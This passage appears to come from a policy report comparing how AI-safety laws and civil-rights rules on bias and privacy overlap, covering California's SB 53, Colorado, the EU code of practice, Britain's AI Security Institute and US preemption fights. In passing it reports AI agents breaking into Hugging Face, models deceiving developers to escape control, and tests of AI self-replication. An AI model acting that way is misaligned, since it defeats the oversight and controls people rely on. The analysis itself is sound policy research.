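None of the four laws requires outside auditors to check both a hiring tool and a frontier model. California requires the largest developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved, but it apparently allows them to report no involvement. Colorado's 2024 act let an employer carry out its own impact assessment or choose a contractor to do it. In the EU, developers evaluate their own most capable models.

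Even if a legislature required independent audits, an audit for pathogen risks would rely on trials with novices, while an audit for bias would rely on employers' records. However, auditors could run one test for bias before release, alongside the tests for dangerous knowledge and without involving an employer. An auditor with access to the model could give it 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the date of birth, and count how often its recommendation changed. This would find a bias in the model but would miss an age limit that an employer added later.

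Auditors also need agreed standards, and neither group has many. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The European Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models, for which it relies on a code of practice.

An office that receives incident reports, checks them and warns other companies could handle both kinds of harm. But most of the kinds of incident that companies must report under SB 53 involve death or bodily injury. On the published facts, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt. It might have had one if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Safety groups therefore have their own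 reason to want a broader definition. The EU's definition, which covers even a single death or breach of fundamental rights, would suit both them and groups concerned with discrimination and privacy better.

The two kinds of incident also differ in how companies discover them. A company may notice within hours that its AI agents have attacked somebody, which makes a 15-day reporting deadline reasonable. Discrimination shows up only when somebody compares many decisions, and an employer that never makes the comparison has nothing to report. A duty to report discrimination therefore achieves little without a duty to look for it. Colorado's 2026 act omits both duties, which were in its 2024 act.

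Whistleblower protection doesn't require testing what the software does. Employees who report wrongdoing need a safe channel and protection from dismissal, whatever the wrongdoing is. SB 53 has strong rules of this kind. The largest developers must let staff report anonymously and must send monthly updates to those who do. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

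But these rules protect only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An engineer who found that a model marked down older applicants would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Neither Colorado act has a whistleblower section. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the whole AI Act, so it protects people who report biased hiring tools as well as those who report dangerous models.

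A liability rule that makes companies pay for harm they carelessly cause could in principle cover both a pandemic and a rejected application. None of the four laws contains such a rule. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or report something, makes misleading statements or breaks its own plan. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The act sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe and provides no compensation for victims.

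Colorado's 2026 act still lets applicants sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and has the court divide the blame between the software company and the employer. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for software companies whose tool the employer used in a way they never intended. This matters in disputes like the one over Workday, which argues that it is only a vendor. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation for breaches of the act's own rules. Only the attorney general can enforce those rules, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

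Liability also deters the two kinds of harm unequally. An employer that expects to pay $20,000 to each person it wrongly rejects has a good reason to check its software. A developer whose model helped cause a pandemic might owe far more than its total assets. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing them gives it no further reason to be careful, which is why safety groups want rules that apply before release.

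### One suspect among a thousand

Some measures against catastrophe make a present harm worse, and the clearest case is monitoring, which can reduce privacy. To catch someone using a chatbot to grow a pathogen, a company has to scan conversations, and it may want to store them and identify the users. Those conversations also include details of people's illnesses, debts and marriages.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. If employees then read the flagged conversations, they invade the privacy of everyone flagged. The filter could also discriminate, for example by flagging people who write in Arabic more often than people who write in English.

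A safety group can reasonably answer that preventing a pandemic justifies some loss of privacy. To limit that loss, a company could scan only for a narrow set of biological topics and quickly delete everything else. Governments could also focus on the companies that sell synthetic DNA, since a would-be attacker needs materials as well as advice. But some conflict between safety and privacy would remain, because a longer record of what users have said will sometimes reveal a plot that a shorter one would not.

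SB 53 neither requires companies to monitor users nor limits such monitoring, though a developer may choose to include monitoring among the safeguards in its plan. In the EU, companies that process personal data to comply with the AI Act must still follow data-protection law, so they need a legal basis for the processing. This is an advantage of having a strong privacy law first. However, the AI Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security, where surveillance is often most intrusive.

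Colorado's laws show how security exceptions can weaken protection even when they aren't written with pandemics in mind. The 2024 act did not restrict a company's ability to detect fraud, security incidents or illegal activity, unless the company used facial recognition. The 2026 act excludes fraud prevention, identity checks and cybersecurity from its definition of a consequential decision. If fraud software wrongly locks someone out of a bank account, that person may therefore have no right to the notice and review that a rejected borrower would get.

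Privacy protections can also hinder work against discrimination. An employer cannot check its rejections for age bias unless it knows applicants' ages, yet iTutorGroup's settlement forbids it to ask for a date of birth before making an offer. As enacted in 2024, the EU act let developers of high-risk systems process some sensitive data to find and correct bias. Rights groups have to weigh privacy against preventing discrimination whether or not they work with safety groups.

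The two groups can also disagree about what should be published. Rights groups depend heavily on published evidence, while a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help the next attacker. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Secrecy is much easier to defend for a pathogen test than for a bias test, which would be of little use to an attacker, so a law that covers both should not apply the same secrecy rule to each.

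### Fewer developers

Safety groups have some reason to prefer a small number of developers. Inspectors can watch three companies more closely than 300, and three sets of model files are easier to guard against theft. A developer that lets anyone download its model's files cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Published models have advantages for rights groups. Researchers can test one for bias without the company's permission, and a hospital can run it on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patients' records elsewhere. Restricting such models could therefore make AI less accountable and worse for privacy.

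Concentration can also make unfair rejections harder to escape. Suppose an applicant tries ten employers, each with a different hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is one in 10 billion. If the tools all use the same model and share the same blind spot, the chance is one in ten. A regulator can correct one model more easily than ten, but until somebody does, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be turned down by all ten employers.

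SB 53 contains a small measure against concentration. It sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people access to computing power. Three seats are for labour representatives and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But the section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its plan.

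### Where the overlap is real

Whistleblower protection serves both causes most fully. California could extend its rules to any employee of an AI developer who reports a serious breach of any law, without inventing a new test or deciding which danger matters more. Incident reporting can also serve both if the definition of an incident includes breaches of people's rights and someone is required to look for them. The same goes for rules on who may audit a company, what records the auditors can see and who pays them.

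Audits, like most documentation and risk assessments, go by the same name in both kinds of law but are mostly different requirements. They measure different things, and frontier AI laws place no duties on employers. Similar wording can hide these differences. California's SB 53 uses "meaningful human oversight" to help define which acts by a model could count as catastrophic, while Colorado's 2026 act uses "meaningful human review" to mean review by a trained person who can overturn a rejection.

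Liability falls in between, since one rule could cover both harms but would do much more to prevent the smaller one. A legislature could add every hiring tool of this kind to SB 53 and still do nothing for the 100,000 applicants if it left the definition of catastrophic risk unchanged. Rights groups offered a place in a frontier bill should therefore negotiate over the definitions first.

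## What happened to bias and privacy in government programmes on AI risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all tried to deal with catastrophic risk and present harms together. Each initially covered bias, privacy or both. By the end of 2025, Donald Trump had revoked the order, a British minister had told the institute not to focus on bias, and the EU's code let developers decide whether discrimination needed a full assessment. Work on weapons and cyberattacks continued in all three places.

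This looks like crowding out, but a programme can also lose one half of its work because somebody objects to that half, regardless of what happens to the other.

### Fifteen months of Biden's order

An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. For the most powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's files from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The same order covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and jobs (The Washington Times, 2023), but those parts mostly instructed agencies.

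| What the order or its agencies started | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on the most powerful models | Ended with the order |
| Model testing by the new US AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Rules for agencies' own AI where it affects people's rights | Replaced in April 2025; impact assessments and appeals stayed, but the explicit duty to look for algorithmic discrimination went |
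| Labor Department guidance for federal contractors on bias in hiring software | Withdrawn |
| A review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers | Had produced no binding limits |

Before Biden issued the order, rights groups sent him a letter, described in Center for American Progress' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public*, asking him to put civil rights, privacy and equity at its centre and to base it on the five principles of the White House's AI Bill of Rights. The AI Bill of Rights dates from 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so the administration did not need a fear of catastrophe to take an interest in discrimination. The fear may have made Biden act sooner or more visibly.

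Most of these groups were pleased with the executive order. National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called it "a bold step". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed its use of existing civil-rights powers against discriminatory AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* (2023).

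Their main complaint was about the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the order directed agencies to study AI in criminal justice but did too little about harmful uses such as discriminatory facial recognition. A campaigner quoted in Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step* (2023) thought the effort would fail without real limits on the police. As the title of The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) suggests, that coalition of civil-rights organisations also wanted Congress to pass a law, which would have been much harder to undo than the order.

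Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The developers' reports on dangerous models ended at the same time as the civil-rights measures. A day later he revoked a 1965 order that had barred federal contractors from discriminating. The guidance on contractors' hiring software rested on that order, so it would have lost its legal basis even if Biden had never mentioned dangerous models.

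In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to AI risk. The order on "woke AI" came out the same day. The Leadership Conference (2025) replied to both that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works.

Twenty months after the president ended the reports, his administration was again interested in dangerous models. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked leading developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

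### Career advice for a teenager

The British government left bias to other bodies when it planned its 2023 summit, as its *AI Safety Summit introduction* explained. But at about the same time, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

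*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out four areas for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. An applicant rejected by biased software could not have complained to it, but the institute could have told the public which models were biased.

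In a progress report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a good early example of research on bias, an experiment in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, then changed the sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 percent.

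The institute also used newer models to repeat an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, and found that the images had improved but the bias remained.

Even so, the institute was already giving less attention to bias by February 2024, a year before it changed its name and while the government that founded it was still in office. The same progress report defined the work on societal impacts as studying how talking to AI systems affects people and what they use them for. The next projects were to concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe.

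### The minister's letter

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which he said his department was addressing elsewhere.

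He gave Parliament a slightly different account on the same day. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Security had taken up most of the institute's effort, but the founding paper listed discrimination among its first four areas of testing, and the institute had published a bias test of its own design. In his letter, Kyle also calls the new arrangement a change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that little was changing.

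The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that studies AI's effects on society, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them. Meyer (2025) asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply when *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* was published.

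In his letter, Kyle said his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid for new ways to tackle discrimination in AI, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that AI systems do what their makers claim.

The first of these had about a month left to run. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that it ended in March 2025, having given a little over £465,000 to four projects. That is about 0.7 percent of the AI Security Institute's annual budget, which the institute puts at £66 million.

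At least the money for research on hiring was well spent. A company called Coefficient Systems had language models rank sets of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, repeating this 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but in no consistent direction. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human-resources job, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering job. An employer who checked only the human-resources results might have concluded that the model favoured women in general. The company turned its method into a free toolkit, and its project partner called for standardised oversight.

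Assurance had more funding, including an £11 million innovation fund that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe. But the fund does not guarantee that anyone will test hiring software for bias.

The government had also just broken up the unit that knew most about the subject. The institute had planned to build on the bias work of several bodies, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was founded in 2018 and later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025, three weeks before the institute was itself renamed, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2025) announced that other teams would absorb the unit. When asked in October where its functions had gone, the minister Murray (2025) listed several parts of the department. The work may well have continued there, but outsiders no longer had one office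 to ask about it.

### Fraud, fake nudes and runaway agents

The AI Security Institute still worked on more than catastrophic risk. In May 2025 its *Our Research Agenda* listed six subjects: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence on people. Neither bias nor privacy is on the list, but crime includes fraud, which already hurts people, and the work on influence covers emotional attachment to chatbots. An institute exercise in July tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, which is a privacy problem as well as a security one.

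The institute's agenda still included the risk of AI running amok, although Meyer thought it had stopped worrying about that too. Its researchers had built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. So the government had kept some present harms and some catastrophic ones on its agenda. Most of them involved a criminal, an enemy or an AI system that had escaped human control, or threatened large numbers of people at once. No attacker is involved when a model gives poorer teenagers less ambitious advice or when hiring software turns away older women.

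Some critics disliked the new emphasis for a different reason. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that military use of the most capable models is itself a threat to national security. On this view, the UK institute had overlooked a danger that fell within even its narrowed idea of safety.

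Ministers have kept to the same priorities since. In 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on cyber defence, how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and how to report near misses. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said that the government's responsibility begins with protecting people from "new social harms". His examples were intimate images made without women's consent and the effect of social media on children.

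British policy still addresses some present harms, and a minister can mention them in the same speech as superintelligence. Rights groups might ask why the list includes fake nudes but not biased hiring. This is probably because almost nobody defends fake nudes, while people disagree about what counts as bias, as Kyle's wording suggests.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute go beyond testing models before release and help build a British industry of AI auditors, which would require a political decision to widen its mandate. They also point out that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Access stopped for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 at the White House's request. Because the institute depends on companies' goodwill, it has a reason to look for dangers that they also want to find, and a developer may be happier to learn that its model helps hackers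 than to see press reports that it discriminates.

### Four compulsory risks in Brussels

The EU AI Act leaves the details of its duties on systemic risk to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but developers can show that they comply with the law by following the code. For most companies, the code's list of risks therefore matters more than the act's definition.

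| Risk | First two drafts | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Developers must consider it, and assess it fully only if they judge it systemic |
| Privacy | "Additional" | Optional | As for discrimination |

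The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented the March version as more streamlined. For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define levels of danger in advance, including one it would consider unacceptable, and have a process for withholding a model that reached that level. It could skip these steps for optional risks. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) pointed out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one. Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, and Laura Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

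The drafters argued that discrimination and privacy leaks are not systemic risks under the act. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they reasoned that weaker software can also discriminate or leak an address. Detailed help with a pathogen, by contrast, may be something only the best models can give.

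They added that other rules, including the act's provisions on high-risk uses and the EU's data-protection law, dealt better with risks to fundamental rights. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, replied to the legal argument. It cited the act's preamble, which names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks. Like Brakel and Uuk in 2022, it also argued that a widely used model spreads an old problem into many products. In a letter to the Commission, lawmakers who had negotiated the act agreed that a model's reach can make a risk systemic.

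Both sides have some support in the text. The definition mentions fundamental rights, so the drafters cannot have meant to exclude them altogether. However, it also contains the word "specific", and a preamble can help interpret a law but cannot override it. CDT's best reply accepts the drafters' test and cites research which found that larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If such prejudice grows with a model's size, it may depend on advanced capabilities. This argument would not bring a crude age limit under the definition, but it would give developers a reason to check for prejudice in their models.

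CDT was also persuasive about the other laws. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on another developer's model. The act's high-risk rules require the company to address risks that it can reduce through the tool's design. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove it, and the model's developer did not have to tell the company much about the training data. Under the EU's law on online platforms, only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess risks to fundamental rights, and a model's developer might not run such a service.

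In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission, the signatories said that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias. An EU code that copied these documents would mostly require companies to do what they had already chosen to do. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had complained about the British change a month earlier, and The Future Society, a nonprofit that also works on the dangers of the most capable models. The dispute was therefore not simply between rights groups and safety groups.

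The final code of 10 July 2025 gave the critics part of what they wanted. Developers must list possible systemic risks and consider risks to fundamental rights when they do so. But the code kept the four compulsory risks and the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer can therefore list discrimination, decide that weaker models discriminate too, and do nothing more about it.

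OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the signatories have assessed risks beyond the four, because the companies send their full reports to the Commission and must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission could not fine anyone for a poor assessment in the first year, because its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026.

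### Displaced or outlived

There is no sign that anyone in the United States gave up work on bias to make room for work on catastrophe, as we would expect if one had displaced the other. Trump revoked the parts of Biden's order on both subjects at once, and he had a separate objection to the part on discrimination. Concern about dangerous models outlived the order because a government that dislikes regulation still wants to know what a foreign enemy could do with a chatbot.

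A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for what happened in Britain. The institute had two dozen researchers when it published its bias test, and it stopped this work after growing to more than 100 technical staff. It also opened a new team on crime when it was renamed. The change of government doesn't explain the decision on its own either, since Labour had already been in office for seven months. Meyer linked the decision to American politics. That same week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and Trump had already rescinded Biden's order. The timing fits, but Kyle gave security as his reason, and none of the published documents shows that he was trying to please Washington.

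The EU comes closest to a case where concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination. Years of worry about catastrophe had led companies to write frameworks about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. When the drafters looked for something companies would sign, they could build on those frameworks, but had nothing as convenient for discrimination. The signatories of the joint letter feared that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code, and according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, a participant in a workshop on the draft said that Europe had to ask less of companies or miss out on innovation. Pressure from industry explains why the list of risks had to be short, and earlier work on catastrophic risk helps to explain which ones stayed on it.

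Yoshua Bengio's role makes it less likely that this was simply a rivalry. He signed the extinction statement and was one of the code's co-chairs, but he also led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which treats biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. CDT quoted that report when it criticised the draft. A few weeks earlier, Kyle had cited the same report to justify keeping loss of control on the British institute's list, without mentioning its findings on bias.

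Officials in Britain and Brussels said that bias should be dealt with elsewhere, and rarely that it was unimportant. The organisers of the 2023 summit referred it to international bodies, Kyle referred it to a programme that was about to end, and the code's drafters left it partly to rules for high-risk AI that the EU has since postponed. A rights group given this answer should ask which office will do the work, how much money that office has, and when the work will begin.

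The legal form of each programme also affected how easily bias could be dropped from its scope. Biden's civil-rights measures lasted until another president signed an order ending them, and the British institute's remit rested on a policy document that a minister could change without a vote. The EU had written fundamental rights into the act itself. The drafters of the code had to argue that the act's definition of systemic risk did not require them to cover discrimination, lawmakers could object that they had misread it, and the final code restored a duty to consider discrimination. The Commission can still ask a developer why it decided that a biased model posed no systemic risk.

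## How American groups united against overriding state AI laws

When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he left the states as the main source of new American rules on AI. Congress and the White House have since tried several times to override those rules. Safety groups wanted states to be free to pass laws on frontier AI, and rights groups wanted to keep state rules on uses like facial recognition and hiring software. Both opposed federal preemption, as did trade unions, parents' organisations and a large part of the Republican Party.

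| Attempt | State laws at risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Laws regulating AI | Congress left preemption out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that federal agencies choose to challenge, including those on algorithmic discrimination | Trump signed it, but an order cannot override state law by itself |
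| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models | The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone |

### Ten years without state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by one vote. One provision, known as the moratorium, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Congress has often replaced state rules with national ones, as it did for food labels in 1990, but this provision included no national rules. Public Citizen found that it would probably override more than 200 state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI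 Regulations for a Decade*.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if each provision affects the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. In a late version, a state that took money from a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk losing its share of a $42.5 billion programme.

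On 12 June, rights groups sent senators The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. No safety group signed it. The signatories warned that the moratorium on state AI laws might stop Colorado, Washington and Virginia from enforcing their standards for facial recognition. Six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were black. The groups also thought the moratorium could eliminate consumer privacy laws completely.

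Safety groups were also lobbying against the moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide and had worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, now the majority leader. By June 30, the institute, the NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies were asking senators to remove the moratorium. CalMatters (2025) reported that opponents ranged from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals.

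Conservatives probably did the most to change Republican votes. According to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, and urged viewers to phone their senators. He also advised Trump by text to stay neutral. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Many conservatives still resented social media companies for what they saw as censorship during the pandemic, and many wanted to keep state laws that protect children.

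At least one Republican, Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, cited the danger of runaway machines. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. She said she would oppose the entire bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so this was a serious threat. If she had carried it out, fear of AI catastrophe would have helped to save state laws on biased software. But no rights group had to invoke that fear, and Greene also objected to the loss of states' rights.

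The opponents still nearly lost when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Campaigners called this condition a loophole that could leave Tennessee without its protections for children and musicians, and Blackburn abandoned the deal (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)). She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision.

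The vote of 99 to 1 on 1 July makes the result look more certain than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that he had lost. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, its opponents needed only four Republicans. Blackburn, one of the most important, had been ready to accept exemptions for children and musicians but none for AI laws on discrimination. The rights groups' success therefore depended a good deal on parents and country singers.

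### An order that named discrimination laws

Supporters of preemption next tried to put it in the annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* describes a letter in which 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent opposed the idea. The bill text that Congress released on 7 December 2025 did not include preemption.

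Four days later Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order told federal agencies to look for state laws to challenge and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. It also called for a proposal that Congress could pass. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that agencies were to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful output, which extended the dispute over "woke AI" to the states.

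Eight civil-rights leaders responded jointly in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading civil rights organizations respond to executive order seeking to bar states*, a statement that no safety group joined. They noted that the order explicitly mentioned laws on algorithmic discrimination. Damon Hewitt, the Lawyers' Committee's head, called the order "a virtual invitation to discrimination" and warned that it would also encourage privacy abuses and unchecked surveillance.

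This was a harder test for the alliance than the moratorium, which had threatened almost every state AI law at once. An administration could try to split its opponents by attacking only the laws on discrimination and leaving those on frontier AI alone. Safety groups would then have to decide whether to use money and political favours to defend rules they had not asked for.

Conservatives were divided as well. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, and its allies asked Congress to override state AI laws temporarily while leaving existing general laws in force. In February the Institute for Family Studies opposed preemption in a letter to the Senate that it led with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), or ARI. The other signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Oxfam America and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy.

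### What the June draft spared

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered safety groups much more than the moratorium had. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the largest developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire federally licensed auditors to check it. Whistleblowers who lost their jobs could get them back with double back pay. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the state laws', did not require anyone to have been harmed. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

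In return, states would for three years lose the power to enforce laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models. The draft expressly exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, along with laws that apply to everyone. It therefore mostly protected state rules on hiring software, though some rules would cover both development and use. The table applies the draft's wording to five kinds of state law.

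| A state law that | Probable result |
|---|---|
| makes employers tell applicants that software is screening them | Survives, as a rule on use |
| forbids age discrimination by any means | Survives, as a general law |
| makes frontier developers publish safety plans | Overridden |
| makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Overridden |
| forbids the sale of a hiring model that marks down older applicants | Open to dispute, since the developer may have to retrain the model |

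Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override California's law on training data, according to Roll Call. Privacy groups therefore had something to lose, even though the draft would leave state rules on the use of AI in place.

Both safety groups and rights groups opposed the draft, though judging by this list, one might have expected safety groups to welcome it and most rights groups to ignore it. Safety groups would exchange state frontier laws for a national one with auditors, while rights groups would gain nothing and lose little immediately. Brad Carson of ARI called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, also opposed it. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

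On 18 June more than 130 groups sent congressional leaders a letter, announced in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In the letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, they argued that one can't separate how a company develops a model from what the model does. A company that must stop its AI from helping someone build a bioweapon has to train it differently. They wrote that the same is true of "an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race". A company could therefore describe a state rule on either as a rule about development and claim that federal law had overridden it.

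This campaign was one of the few to combine catastrophe and discrimination in a single argument. The argument worked without ranking the two dangers or requiring anyone to believe in both. The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Now Institute, whose chief AI scientist thinks claims about extinction are unsubstantiated. The campaign is a strong example of the kind of agreement Stix and Maas discuss, in which people support one policy for different reasons.

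The argument overreaches in places, though. A court could give the word "specifically" its ordinary meaning and let a state punish a biased loan decision regardless of how the lender fixed its software. The letter also lists race discrimination among the things a state might no longer be able to stop, although general discrimination laws would remain. Its better point is that a company could argue in court for years that a state law regulates development, and an attorney general with a small budget might give up before the judge decided. Colorado's small budget for enforcing its new AI law would not pay for a long court case.

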